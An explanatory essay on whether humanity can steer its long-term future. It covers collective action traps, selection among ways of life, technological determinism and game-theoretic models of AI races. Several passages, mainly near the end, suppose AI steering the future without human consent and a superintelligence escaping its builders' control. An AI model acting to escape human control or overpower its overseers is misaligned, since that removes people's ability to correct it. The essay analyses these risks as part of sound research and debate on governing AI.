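# Collective steering of transformative technology and the role of shared goals

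## What it means for humanity to steer its future

In writing about the long-term future, steering means acting on large-scale, long-run preferences with enough foresight and coordination to affect the outcome. People deliberately decide which drugs to license, where to put a power station, and whether to buy a car. It is less clear that anyone decides where technology as a whole takes a society over a century or more. That direction may only be the combined result of many smaller decisions made for unrelated reasons.

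*The Choice Transition* (Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D, 2024) asks which forces are needed to explain events at different points in the past. Ten billion years ago it was physics, since the main events were things like the formation of galaxies. Ten million years ago it was biological evolution, and ten thousand years ago, as farming spread, it was culture. None of these forces was guided by a view of where it would lead. Even culture worked largely by imitation, and people made cheese long before anyone knew about bacteria. Humans can look ahead, and they do it well on small and medium scales, as when they plan a building or vaccinate a population. They have done less well on the largest scale. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D cite nuclear weapons, social media and climate change, and doubt that the present looks much like what people in the 1870s hoped for their great-great-grandchildren.

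### What steering requires

On this account, an actor or coalition that wants to steer the future needs enough power to affect it, along with foresight, concern for the long run and the ability to coordinate.

Steering requires foresight beyond ordinary planning. A government that plans a railway, for example, would also have to anticipate how the railway will affect cities, land prices and politics, and which new interests will form around it. Concern for the long run means caring enough about these distant effects to make sacrifices for them now. Coordination means that people who agree on a direction can act on it together despite conflicts of interest, market failures and lobbying by those who benefit from the status quo.

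An attempt to steer the future can fail if any one of these is too weak. If people care about the long term but cannot act jointly, the outcome is whatever their separate decisions add up to. A tightly organized government with no interest in the next century will shape it only through the side effects of current policies.

All three are matters of degree, and people have always had some of each. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D list several serious, large-scale attempts to shape the world: the framing of the US constitution, the abolition of slavery, the founding of the United Nations, the rise of communism and the campaigns against climate change. The constitution is perhaps the clearest case of people deliberately planning for the distant future. John Adams wrote in 1787 that the institutions then taking shape in America "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years", and that if they set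 out wrong, only accident could put them right. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls the remark prophetic and cites how long some constitutions have lasted as evidence that particular decisions can shape what comes after them.

Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D think that neither the number of supporters nor the competence of the organizers explains very well which projects on the list succeeded, and that all of them had important consequences that nobody expected, over decades or longer. This is a judgement about a handful of famous cases, and they do not test it against a wider sample. Still, it is especially relevant to the foresight requirement. Assadi, whose paper is mainly about coordination, says that choosing the future would require a great deal of knowledge about the long-run effects of different actions, and thinks it very doubtful that anyone can have that knowledge.

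### Forces that nobody chose

Where people do not steer, factors such as old decisions and natural constraints determine the outcome. Legal codes, political institutions and the corporation as a way of organizing business all came from old decisions that have become hard to change. Natural constraints include the fact that people have to eat, and that engineers have so far found it far easier to make a useful solar panel than an affordable fusion reactor.

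The most important forces here arise from interactions among large numbers of people. Markets are the standard example. Many people like to eat meat, and their combined purchases have produced factory farming, which many people find repugnant and hardly any shopper set out to create. Arms races are similar, as is the spread of ideas that catch on because they are easy to repeat.

Many of these cases stem from a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) gives an example in which a hundred families bid for a hundred houses, some in better school districts than others. If one family takes on a second job, it can outbid its neighbours for a better house. Every other family has the same reason to do this, and a family that refuses will end up with one of the worst houses.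 Once all of them have second jobs, each family gets the house it would have had anyway, but the parents work longer hours. Everyone would prefer that no family had a second job, but no family can bring that about by quitting alone.

The same structure appears between states. Assadi attributes the failure of nuclear disarmament to a collective action problem, and notes that even protection against asteroids and supervolcanoes benefits every country, whether or not it has paid.

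### Bad choices and outcomes without a chooser

Whether anyone chose an outcome is a separate question from whether the outcome is bad, as one of Alexander's thought experiments helps to show. Alexander imagines a country with two rules. Every person must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks, and if anyone breaks a rule, criticizes the rules or fails to enforce them, everybody else must unite to kill that person. All the citizens, including the leaders, hate this system, but it survives because each of them expects the others to enforce it.

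If a cruel dictator had ordered the shocks instead, the citizens would suffer just as much, but someone would have chosen their suffering. They could try to persuade the dictator or get rid of him. In Alexander's version there is nobody to persuade, because everyone already agrees that the shocks should stop, but the citizens have no way to stop all at once.

Under Assadi's more careful definition, a future is unchosen if it differs persistently and significantly from what the dominant actors would have picked had they been able to set the course deliberately before the competition began. A compromise that leaves everybody partly dissatisfied still counts as chosen, provided it lies within the range of deals those actors would have accepted. So does competition that someone set up for a purpose, as when a constitution makes politicians compete for votes. An unchosen future may still be worth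 choosing. Competition between firms, for example, has given people many things they wanted, partly because a firm has to satisfy customers to win.

A trend that nobody chose is not necessarily harmful, and a group that succeeded in steering its future could choose something terrible. However, nothing built into an unchosen process ensures that it will keep benefiting people once the conditions that made it beneficial have changed.

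### The Choice Transition

Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D use "Choice Transition" for the change from a world where steering is one weak influence among many to one where it governs how major new forces arise and how much weight they have. For this to happen, whoever is steering must be able to keep outside forces from displacing them, and must also understand and control the forces their own activity produces, such as factions or bureaucracies with their own aims.

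The paper argues that such a change would probably be permanent. Physics gave rise to life, and biological evolution gave rise to culture, but in each case nothing in the earlier process could foresee the later one and prevent it. An actor that steers well could see a rival force coming and decide whether to allow it. Such an actor might give up control on purpose, but the paper describes this as unlikely. It predicts a gradual transition, like the Industrial Revolution, and says that people may one day look back on the present as its early phase.

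Their best guess is that some actor will very likely get there eventually. They say it might not happen if the world grows more complex faster than anyone's foresight improves, or if people decide the prospect is too alarming and avoid it, though avoiding it would itself take a good deal of steering. The guess does not rest on a model or a numerical estimate. Permanent control would require whoever was steering to keep predicting new forces correctly and managing their own internal politics indefinitely, and no institution so far has come close to doing that.

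The transition need not involve a single ruler. A world of many people with different preferences would qualify if they were good enough at spotting developments that all of them would regret, and at acting together to avoid them. They could still disagree about what they wanted and leave most other decisions to individuals. The paper suggests that a liberal democracy with a sufficiently well-informed electorate would fit this description. It acknowledges that the decentralized version faces extra hurdles, because people with varied aims find it harder to act coherently and because the interactions between many actors are harder to predict than one actor's plans.

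A dictator, an AI system or a movement with a fixed ideology might also end up steering. The concept is neutral about values, so it covers both the best and the worst of these outcomes. People who take the possibility seriously therefore soon ask who will steer, and towards what.

### Earlier forms of the idea

Older versions of the idea put much more weight on a central controller. A commenter on *The Choice Transition* pointed to C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* (1943). Lewis argued that, at the last stage of the conquest of nature, humanity's power over its own nature would in practice belong to a small class of "Conditioners", who could shape all later generations as they pleased. The reply was that the essay owed something to Lewis but assumed less, since it required only the ability to manage what emerges when people interact, not a ruling minority or perfect control over later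 human beings.

"The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes futures in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent life but gradually eliminates everything that people now care about. Bostrom argued that under certain conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this, and discussed the "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Assadi counts the paper among the relatively few works to discuss at length what he calls an evolutionary future, one that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. The idea of a singleton overlaps with that of a Choice Transition, but they differ because a singleton might have no long-term preferences, and a society could go through a Choice Transition without solving all of its internal coordination problems.

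Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch", published on the blog Slate Star Codex in July 2014, brought the argument together in a more general form. The title refers to a poem by Allen Ginsberg that uses the name of an ancient god for whatever makes civilization cruel. Alexander uses the name for a pattern that no one directs. People competing for one thing get a chance to gain more of it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who take the chance prosper, and the rest have to follow or fall behind. In the end everyone's relative position is about the same and everyone is worse off.

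Alexander gives four reasons why this has not yet ruined everything. Resources are plentiful for now. Physical limits stop some forms of exploitation, since exhausted workers produce little. Firms and politicians have to please customers and voters. People also coordinate through governments, social codes and many other means. The essay's worrying claim is that technology weakens the first three. For example, a machine that picks coffee better than a person can removes the plantation owner's reason to keep workers content.

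Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander's account is too pessimistic because it seems to assume entirely selfish behaviour, and that even slightly less selfish people would change the outcome. The objection has force where people could escape a trap if some of them made a small sacrifice for the common good, but less where competition removes those who make it. Alexander says explicitly that a kind employer in a cut-throat industry faces the same pressure as a greedy one. Determining how much of modern life resembles the second situation requires empirical evidence beyond a list of vivid examples.

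Alexander's remedy was a "gardener", a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best humans in all domains) that shares human values and is strong enough to suppress competition altogether. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D also describe their transition as roughly the decline of Alexander's Moloch, but their later essay differs most clearly from his in leaving room for a broad coalition to bring it about.

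### Why AI has made the question pressing

If technology were changing slowly, much of this could have remained a theoretical discussion. Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D gave several reasons in 2024 for thinking that AI would make it a practical problem. AI might help people foresee consequences and reach agreements. It might also do the steering itself, with or without human consent, or leave less room for anyone to steer. For example, a company today can act on its owners' and employees' values partly because its rivals cannot expand at will and are restrained by the consciences of their own staff. A business run by AI might face neither limit. If AI automated research, including research on AI, all of this could happen quickly.

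In September 2026, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, and has a commercial interest in how people see its products. But more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that build the most capable general-purpose systems, expressed a similar concern in July when they signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They described a collective action problem in which each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow down together.

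Few of those involved say that the outcome is already fixed. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from AI depends on what developers and governments do and is not a set probability. Karpf (2026), a sharp critic of Amodei, agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, since regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. Karpf disagrees with Amodei about who should be in charge. Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf doubts that such an industry should police itself.

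In his November essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which means making an AI system behave as its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A single company can delay its own model, but the others can still use the time to catch up.

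## How competition can settle the future without anyone choosing it

A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and the same can happen to a village, a state or a whole way of life. The loss may hardly matter over a few years, but over many centuries such small losses can determine which ways of life exist, even though nobody intended the result.

The process is a form of selection. Some group takes up a practice that gives it an advantage, such as more food, more children, cheaper goods or better weapons. The group then grows, or takes land and customers from its neighbours. The neighbours can copy the practice, move out of reach, or keep their old ways and dwindle. In each case the practice spreads, and nobody needs to want everyone to follow it. The first group may only have wanted to get through a bad winter, and some of its neighbours may have copied it with regret.

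### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose that 1% of a population follows one way of life and 99% follows another, and that the smaller group grows 2% faster in each period. After one period, the ratio of the smaller group to the larger is 1.02 times what it was. After two periods it is 1.02 × 1.02 times what it was, and so on. If p₀ is the smaller group's starting share, pₜ its share after t periods and s its growth advantage, then:

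pₜ / (1 − pₜ) = p₀ / (1 − p₀) × (1 + s)ᵗ

For the group to go from 1% to 99%, the ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. This takes ln(9,801) / ln(1 + s) periods, which is about 464 for an advantage of 2% and about 50 for an advantage of 20%.

| Growth advantage per period | Periods to reach 10% | Periods to reach 50% | Periods to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,399 | 4,597 | 9,195 |
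| 2% | 121 | 232 | 464 |
| 20% | 13 | 25 | 50 |

Very little seems to happen for a long time. With a 2% advantage, the group needs 121 periods to grow from 1% of the population to 10%, but only another 111 to reach 50%. If a period is a generation of 25 years, growing from 1% to 99% takes about 11,600 years, roughly as long as people have been farming. People living in any one century of that time might not notice the change.

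The calculation assumes that the advantage stays constant, that children keep their parents' way of life and that nobody switches. The change would be faster if people copied the advantageous practice, and it would slow or reverse if a different practice became advantageous.

A group's share can also fall without its numbers falling. Econlib (2009) made this point in a discussion of the economist Robin Hanson's views on population. People who have fewer children than others will end up as a small fraction of the whole, but the number of their descendants need not decline as long as they keep replacing themselves. In the example above, if the larger group grew by 1% per period, it would be about a hundred times its original size by the time its share had fallen to 1%. The slower group can survive where there is room for both, but it is in danger when both need the same land or customers and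 the faster one can take them.

### The spread of farming

Assadi's main historical example is farming, which involved this kind of contest over land. Farmers could get more food from a given area than hunter-gatherers, so their societies supported more people. As farming populations grew, they came into conflict with hunter-gatherers over territory, and the larger side tended to win. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. After thousands of years, nearly everyone in the world was a farmer.

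Assadi considers this reading of the evidence plausible but not settled. It allows for local decisions. A band may have had good reasons to start planting, and its members may have discussed it at length. But they were deciding how to feed themselves, and nobody was in a position to decide whether foraging should disappear from most of the world. Going back was also difficult, because a population that had grown on farmed food was usually too large to live by hunting and gathering on the same land.

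Many early farmers seem to have been worse off than the foragers they replaced. Assadi cites studies of skeletal remains as evidence that the farmers were more malnourished and diseased, and quotes the geographer Jared Diamond, who called the adoption of farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, since no one chose it for humanity.

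The health evidence is harder to interpret than Diamond's phrase suggests. Many diseases mark the bones only if a person lives with them for some time, so a clean skeleton may belong to someone who died quickly, and more bone damage can mean that more people were surviving an illness. Conditions also varied from place to place. Some historians reject the broader claim that ordinary people gained almost nothing between the first farms and the first factories.

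Assadi's argument does not depend entirely on this dispute. Even if early farmers turned out to have been healthier than foragers, farming would still have spread without a collective decision, though the outcome would look more like good luck. The health evidence matters more to the claim that competition can make life worse for most people for a very long time. Few cases besides farming are old enough to test that claim, which is a reason to be careful about how much weight to put on it.

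### Does competition drive technology?

Farming could be an exception, since Stone Age people had no way to coordinate across continents. In a 2015 article, the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that something similar has shaped technological change in general.

The article was a partial defence of technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely according to its own logic and reshapes society. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, several scholars wrote about technology almost as if it had a will. Lewis Mumford wrote of "the Machine", and Jacques Ellul of "la technique". A later generation, the social constructivists, replied that a close look at history shows only people with interests and ideas, making decisions. Early bicycle designers, for example, had competing visions, and nothing guaranteed that the bicycle would look the way it does now. By the time Dafoe was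 a student, scholars used "technological determinist" mainly as a label for their opponents.

Dafoe argued that both sides can be right at different scales. Researchers who study particular inventions tend to find choice and accident, while those who study centuries find regular trends, such as faster transport and stronger materials. In a February 2025 interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, he compared the dispute to one about waves. Scientists who study wind and thrown stones can explain the ripples on a pond. They would still be wrong to dismiss a colleague who notices that the tides follow the moon, even if that colleague cannot yet say how the moon moves water.

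Dafoe thinks military and economic competition is the missing mechanism behind long-run technological trends. A small group can build or refuse almost anything it likes, but if it wants its way of life to last and spread, it needs resources, so it has to compete economically. Eventually it also has to withstand its neighbours militarily. Dafoe pictures these pressures as layers of selection, with psychology and culture at the bottom, economic and military competition above them, and the natural environment at the top, since a society can beat all its rivals and still exhaust its own land. In his summary, technology only opens a door, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

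This claim applies to large populations under sustained competition over long periods. It allows much freedom in the short run, in isolated places, and in matters that have little effect on wealth or power. It also does not imply that any given invention had to take the form it did.

Dafoe's example of a society that deliberately resisted competitive pressure is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. Early in their rule, which lasted about 250 years, they brought firearm production under central control and paid gunmakers not to make guns. Dafoe says the technology was eventually forgotten, but this is probably too strong, because many villages kept guns to drive animals away from their crops. Japan did, however, fall far behind Western powers in military technology. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steam-powered warships, demonstrated their cannon, demanded that Japan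 open to trade and promised to return with more ships. Within about 15 years the shogunate had collapsed, and the new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

The case supports Dafoe's view that a society can hold out only as long as stronger outsiders leave it alone, but it also shows that this can be a long time. As the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out, Japan is a group of islands and was hard to invade. A state on the Asian steppe would not have been left alone for two centuries.

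Other evidence suggests that competition explains less than the Japanese story implies. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (Haym and Motin, 2025) asks why Japan succeeded in modernizing its state while Qing China failed. Both faced threats from abroad, so a threat alone was not enough to bring about modernization. *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* reaches a similar conclusion about gunpowder. The technology came from China, and armies across Eurasia used it expertly, yet by the 1700s Europeans dominated it. According to the article, competition alone cannot explain this dominance, which resulted from regional differences in political incentives and military conditions. These findings are compatible with selection, which works because some groups fail to adapt. But they mean that competition explains which practices eventually spread much better than it predicts who will adopt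 them or when.

The theory is also difficult to test, as Dafoe acknowledges. States and firms try to anticipate threats. When they succeed, a government adopts a technology long before any rival forces it to, and the competitive pressure never becomes visible. A historian could then explain the decision equally well by ideology or a desire for national greatness. Clear cases like Japan's are rare, and the theory can count both wars and the absence of wars as evidence.

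### The objection about agency

Critics also object on political grounds that if experts keep calling a technology inevitable, people may stop trying to shape or refuse it. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars of technology widely recognize an antidemocratic slant in determinism, and studies how citizens come to believe that certain technologies are obligatory. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe describes how critics apply this objection to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost anything a person can. They say that treating AGI as inevitable deprives citizens of the agency to imagine something different.

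Dafoe replies that a naive picture of what people can change doesn't help them. He argues that some efforts meet equal pressure in the opposite direction, so people who want to influence history should work on changes that will last. This is reasonable advice, but it assumes that someone can tell which changes will last, and the people who judge this often have a stake in the answer. Dafoe was by then a director at Google DeepMind, which develops frontier AI.

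In *AI Governance*, Dafoe describes talking points that Mark Zuckerberg prepared for an appearance before the US Congress. If anyone proposed breaking up Facebook, Zuckerberg planned to answer that this would "strengthen Chinese companies". Dafoe uses the example to show how competition pushes other values aside, but it could equally show a powerful firm appealing to competition to avoid regulation. Whether the competitive pressure was real depends on facts about Facebook and its Chinese rivals that a general theory of history cannot supply.

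### Evolutionary futures and value erosion

If this kind of selection continued without effective control, the result would be what Assadi calls an evolutionary future. He uses the term only for futures in which humanity survives. A nuclear war might also result from a collective action problem, but it would be a different kind of failure from centuries of competition that led to an unintended outcome.

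Such a future could be good or bad, whereas Dafoe's "value erosion" is always a loss. When protecting something people value would reduce performance in a high-stakes contest, competition favours those who give it up, so competitors come under pressure to do so. Safety is the usual example in discussions of races to build AI, but Dafoe thinks competition could also erode privacy, equality and environmental sustainability. In the long run, the countries, organizations or AI systems that spread might be ones that permanently entrench values almost everyone would now reject.

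Value erosion could be an enormous loss even if the future still had value, because, as Assadi points out, the best possible future might be many times better than a good one. The traits that help a way of life spread may overlap with those that make it worth living, but there is no reason to expect a perfect match. Assadi does not settle the separate dispute over how bad an unchosen future would be.

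A common objection is that people became richer, healthier and freer over the past few centuries, even as technology advanced and states and firms competed fiercely. Dafoe replies that earlier technological revolutions, such as farming, did not obviously improve people's lives, and that the gains since the Industrial Revolution may have depended on human labour being useful. Machines made workers more productive, and later economies did especially well with workers who were educated and free, so a state could become stronger by treating its people well. This connection could weaken if AI replaced human labour more than it assisted it and governments needed less support from their citizens.

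Dafoe presents this explanation of the last two centuries as a possibility, and it would be hard to prove. But because it may be true, anyone who cites the modern record as an objection has to explain why competition and human welfare have gone together, and then show that the reason will continue to apply.

### Two ways the result could become permanent

Industry later transformed the societies that farming had created, as new technology changed which practices gave an advantage. Assadi suggests that such changes could eventually stop. If technological progress ended, no further revolution would upset the existing order, and whatever practices were winning at that point might stay dominant indefinitely. He calls this a stable equilibrium.

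Competition could also change what the actors want. Suppose people found a way, after a long period of rivalry, to stop competing and choose their future together. They would choose according to the values they had by then, which competition might already have altered. They might see nothing wrong with a world their ancestors would have hated.

Assadi's first example involves digital minds, which would run on computers and be easy to copy and modify. If they became the world's main inhabitants and decision-makers in an uncontrolled economy, the versions that did their jobs best would multiply. Those versions might concentrate better, be more committed to work, be happier while working or be more afraid of doing badly. Traits that did not help would tend to disappear, just as whales lost their feet. In an extreme version that Assadi takes from Bostrom, digital minds would lose conscious experience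 altogether because it did not help them compete.

Selection among such minds could be very fast. A type with a 20% advantage in each round of copying would grow from 1% to 99% of the population in about 50 rounds, or just over four years if each round took a month.

The ability to copy and edit digital minds could also prevent values from changing. Assadi notes that AI systems need not age or die, and that people might be able to restore a system to an earlier state if its goals drifted. Whether digital minds would speed up change or prevent it therefore depends on who controls the copying and for what purpose.

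His other example is the settlement of space by many groups that nobody coordinates. Some spend part of their resources on art, comfort or research, while others spend everything on producing more settlers and claiming more territory. The second type would tend to reach new places first, so most of the universe might eventually belong to agents whose main goal was to make more of themselves. This would combine the two routes, because competition would have changed what the settlers wanted and, once space was full, there might be nothing left to disturb the result.

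Hanson (2008) considers the same kind of frontier and asks what mix of "personalities" would live there. Some settlers might strip their surroundings as fast as possible, while others might try to disturb them very little. He thinks the mix depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era, so expansion into space would not by itself produce the grim outcome.

Both scenarios are highly speculative, as Assadi says. They also require that offspring or copies closely resemble their originals, because an advantage cannot build up unless it is passed on.

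### Why costly practices survive today

Modern life does not look much like this. People and governments do many things that put them at some competitive disadvantage, and nothing terrible seems to happen to them. This room to keep uncompetitive practices is a kind of slack.

Assadi's example of a common practice that is a competitive handicap is the regulation of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels although it is generally safer. A country that relaxed its rules could use more energy while avoiding the medical bills and lost working hours that come from air pollution. He admits that the example is controversial but expects that most readers can think of one of their own. Some features of political constitutions and the world's religions have lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. Assadi accepts that choice and imitation seem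 to play a larger part in the modern world than the growth of some groups at the expense of others.

These cases are weaker evidence against selection than they first appear. If better nuclear policy gave a country a growth advantage of 0.1% per year, countries with that policy would need more than 9,000 years to go from 1% to 99% of the total. In the roughly 70 years that civilian nuclear power has existed, their share would have risen only from 1% to 1.07%. A practice that slightly slows growth would therefore be expected to survive for a few generations whether or not selection was at work.

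Fast technological change also interrupts the process. A practice that helps with one generation of technology may become useless with the next before it has time to take over. Assadi mentions the saying that generals always fight the last war, which is a criticism because wars change. In the earlier example, if the 2% advantage lasted for only 100 periods, the smaller group would reach about 7% of the population. If the other side then had the advantage for 100 periods, the group would fall back to 1%.

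Military pressure has weakened as well. Wiblin suggested to Dafoe that Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, hardly sets its housing policy out of fear of invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a great deal and that the world now has much more of a shared culture. He added that claims about falling behind a rival can still influence domestic politics in almost any country.

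### Why the slack may not last

Assadi gives two reasons to think modern conditions could be temporary. One follows from the point about technology. If progress slows or stops, selection will again have time to act on institutions.

The other concerns wealth. People can afford costly practices because average incomes are far above what they need to survive. If there is any limit to the wealth people can get from a fixed amount of resources, income per person must eventually stop growing. Population could continue to grow until incomes fell back to subsistence, as the economist Thomas Malthus described in 1798. The period since the Industrial Revolution would then have been a short break between two Malthusian eras, and people struggling to survive would again have little to spare for anything that did not help them do so.

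Assadi takes this argument from Hanson, who set it out in 2009 in *This is the Dream Time*. Hanson imagines that distant descendants will find the present's rapid growth and globally integrated economy strange, but will be struck most by how much people's lives were ruled by false beliefs and by values that did not help them survive and reproduce. He calls the present the "dreamtime", a brief period "when delusions drove history". People tend to have fewer children as their societies become richer, which is odd from an evolutionary point of view. But some groups, such as the Hutterites, a Christian community in North America, have not followed this trend and grow much faster than their neighbours. If they kept their habits for long enough, they would make up most of the population.

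That condition is demanding. A contributor to *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, an online discussion of Hanson's argument, pointed out that even after ideas favouring large families had won, a new idea could at any time persuade people to spend their resources on spreading it instead of on having children, and population growth would fall again. Ideas can spread between families much faster than families grow, so high fertility has to survive every new fashion and ideology for many generations. Hanson's prediction is most convincing if culture stops changing quickly, as he expects.

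The argument about physical limits is stronger. An economy that grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years would end up about 10⁸⁶ times its present size, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Growth at modern rates therefore seems very unlikely to continue for even a small part of the time that humanity might survive. But it could go on for centuries, and Malthusian poverty would follow only if nobody limited population growth in the meantime.

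In more recent posts, Hanson worries that weak selection is itself dangerous because it allows "cultural drift", in which a society under little competitive pressure gradually adopts habits that damage it. Unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than "mass death and fragmentation", he expects civilizations to keep falling and rising indefinitely. In that case, the slack could run out long before humanity reached any physical limit.

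## Why AI developers and states race when they would rather not

Unlike the slow selection among ways of life, a race to build powerful AI could be over in a few years, and those taking part know that they are in one. Some of them would prefer to go slower, as the 2026 calls for pacing showed. (Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the capabilities of frontier AI advance.)

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, has two standard explanations for why AI developers and states race when they would rather not. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing even if it is sure the other will hold back. In a stag hunt, each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too, but it can't be.

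### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

The stag hunt is named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Suppose there are two hunters. A share of the stag is worth 10 to each, a hare is worth 4, and a hunter who waits for the stag after the other has left gets 0. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player choosing the row, and the second is the other player's.

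| Stag hunt | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 10, 10 | 0, 4 |
| Hunt hare | 4, 0 | 4, 4 |

If both hunt the stag, a hunter who switches to hares gets 4 instead of 10. If both hunt hares, a hunter who switches to the stag gets 0 instead of 4. Each outcome is a Nash equilibrium, which means that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Both hunters prefer the stag, but they can get stuck with hares.

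Suppose two AI developers can each hold back or race. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if we change one payoff, so that a developer that races while the other holds back gets 12 instead of 4.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Other holds back | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| Race | 12, 0 | 4, 4 |

Each developer now does better by racing, whatever the other does: it gets 12 instead of 10 if the other holds back, and 4 instead of 0 if the other races. The only equilibrium is for both to race, although both would be better off if neither did.

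The remedy depends on which of these games the developers are playing. In the stag hunt, they mainly need reassurance, so a way to verify that the others are keeping an agreement may be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by racing even with proof that its rival is holding back, so someone has to change the payoffs, for example with a penalty for racing. With the numbers above, a penalty of more than 2 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and a penalty of more than 4 would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. If the same parties meet repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can serve as the penalty.

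Even in a stag hunt, cooperation can require a lot of trust. If a stag is worth 10, a hare is worth 4, and a hunter's partner stays with probability p, waiting for the stag is worth 10p on average. This at least matches the hare when p is 0.4 or more. With five partners who decide independently and must all stay, the hunter needs 10p⁵ to be at least 4, so each partner must stay with a probability of at least about 0.83. If the stag were worth 40, this threshold would fall to about 0.63. It would also fall if the partners tended to stay or leave together, reaching 0.4 for the original stag if they always did.

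### A model of an AI race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, calculated how much safety competing AI teams would give up to finish first. In their model, each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s, using the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

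Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all of them choose the same level of safety, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than a rival's victory. The gain is therefore εse/μ. The cost is ε/n, the added chance of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at:

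s = μ / (en)

If μ is at least as large as en, the teams take every precaution. The model has similar formulas for teams that know their own capability or everyone's. When μ = 1, capability and safety have equal ranges, and the chance of disaster is as follows.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
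| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity always reduces the danger, and so does a larger μ, because skipping precautions then helps a team less. Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race.

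Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know nothing about their capabilities. If they know everything about them, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, so a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

Two ignorant teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 face something like a prisoner's dilemma. In equilibrium, each has a 25% chance of building an AI that works. If both took every precaution, each would have a 50% chance. But if one team did so, the other could raise its own chance to about 54% by cutting its safety to 0.82.

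Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could build trust, merge or agree on common aims. In their model, common aims help even if nobody enforces them, because a team that would be fairly happy with a rival's success gains less by beating it. However, the model assumes that skipping precautions makes a team faster and can't show how much faster, which affects the size of the danger.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can keep adjusting their speed, from a full pause to a flat-out race, while safety research advances. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and pacing themselves are both equilibria, much as in the stag hunt. Greater danger, faster safety research and more patient firms all favour pacing. But racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can build.

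*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which reviews several race models, reports that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain when firms can respond to each other. A likely reason is that a firm can't go slowly on the condition that its rival does too unless it can see what the rival is doing.

### The Manhattan Trap

Governments could penalize firms for racing, but states have no government above them to do the same. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that states could still avoid a race to superintelligence because they are in a "trust dilemma", a version of the stag hunt in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to.

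Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions that they attribute to supporters of such a project. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The other is that states know this and act rationally to protect their own survival. Katzke and Futerman do not defend either assumption, but argue that anyone who accepts both should also expect a race to be extremely dangerous.

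The earliest danger is war. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to end up at America's mercy would have reason to attack the data centres of an American superintelligence project before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then it would have no reason to race. It could try to hide the project, but such large data centres would be hard to hide. Or its rivals might not attack because they expected to win, but then the race would be very close.

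A successful project might then lose control of what it had built. An AI able to overpower every military would be the worst possible system to lose control of. It would probably have to improve very quickly to gain such an advantage, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

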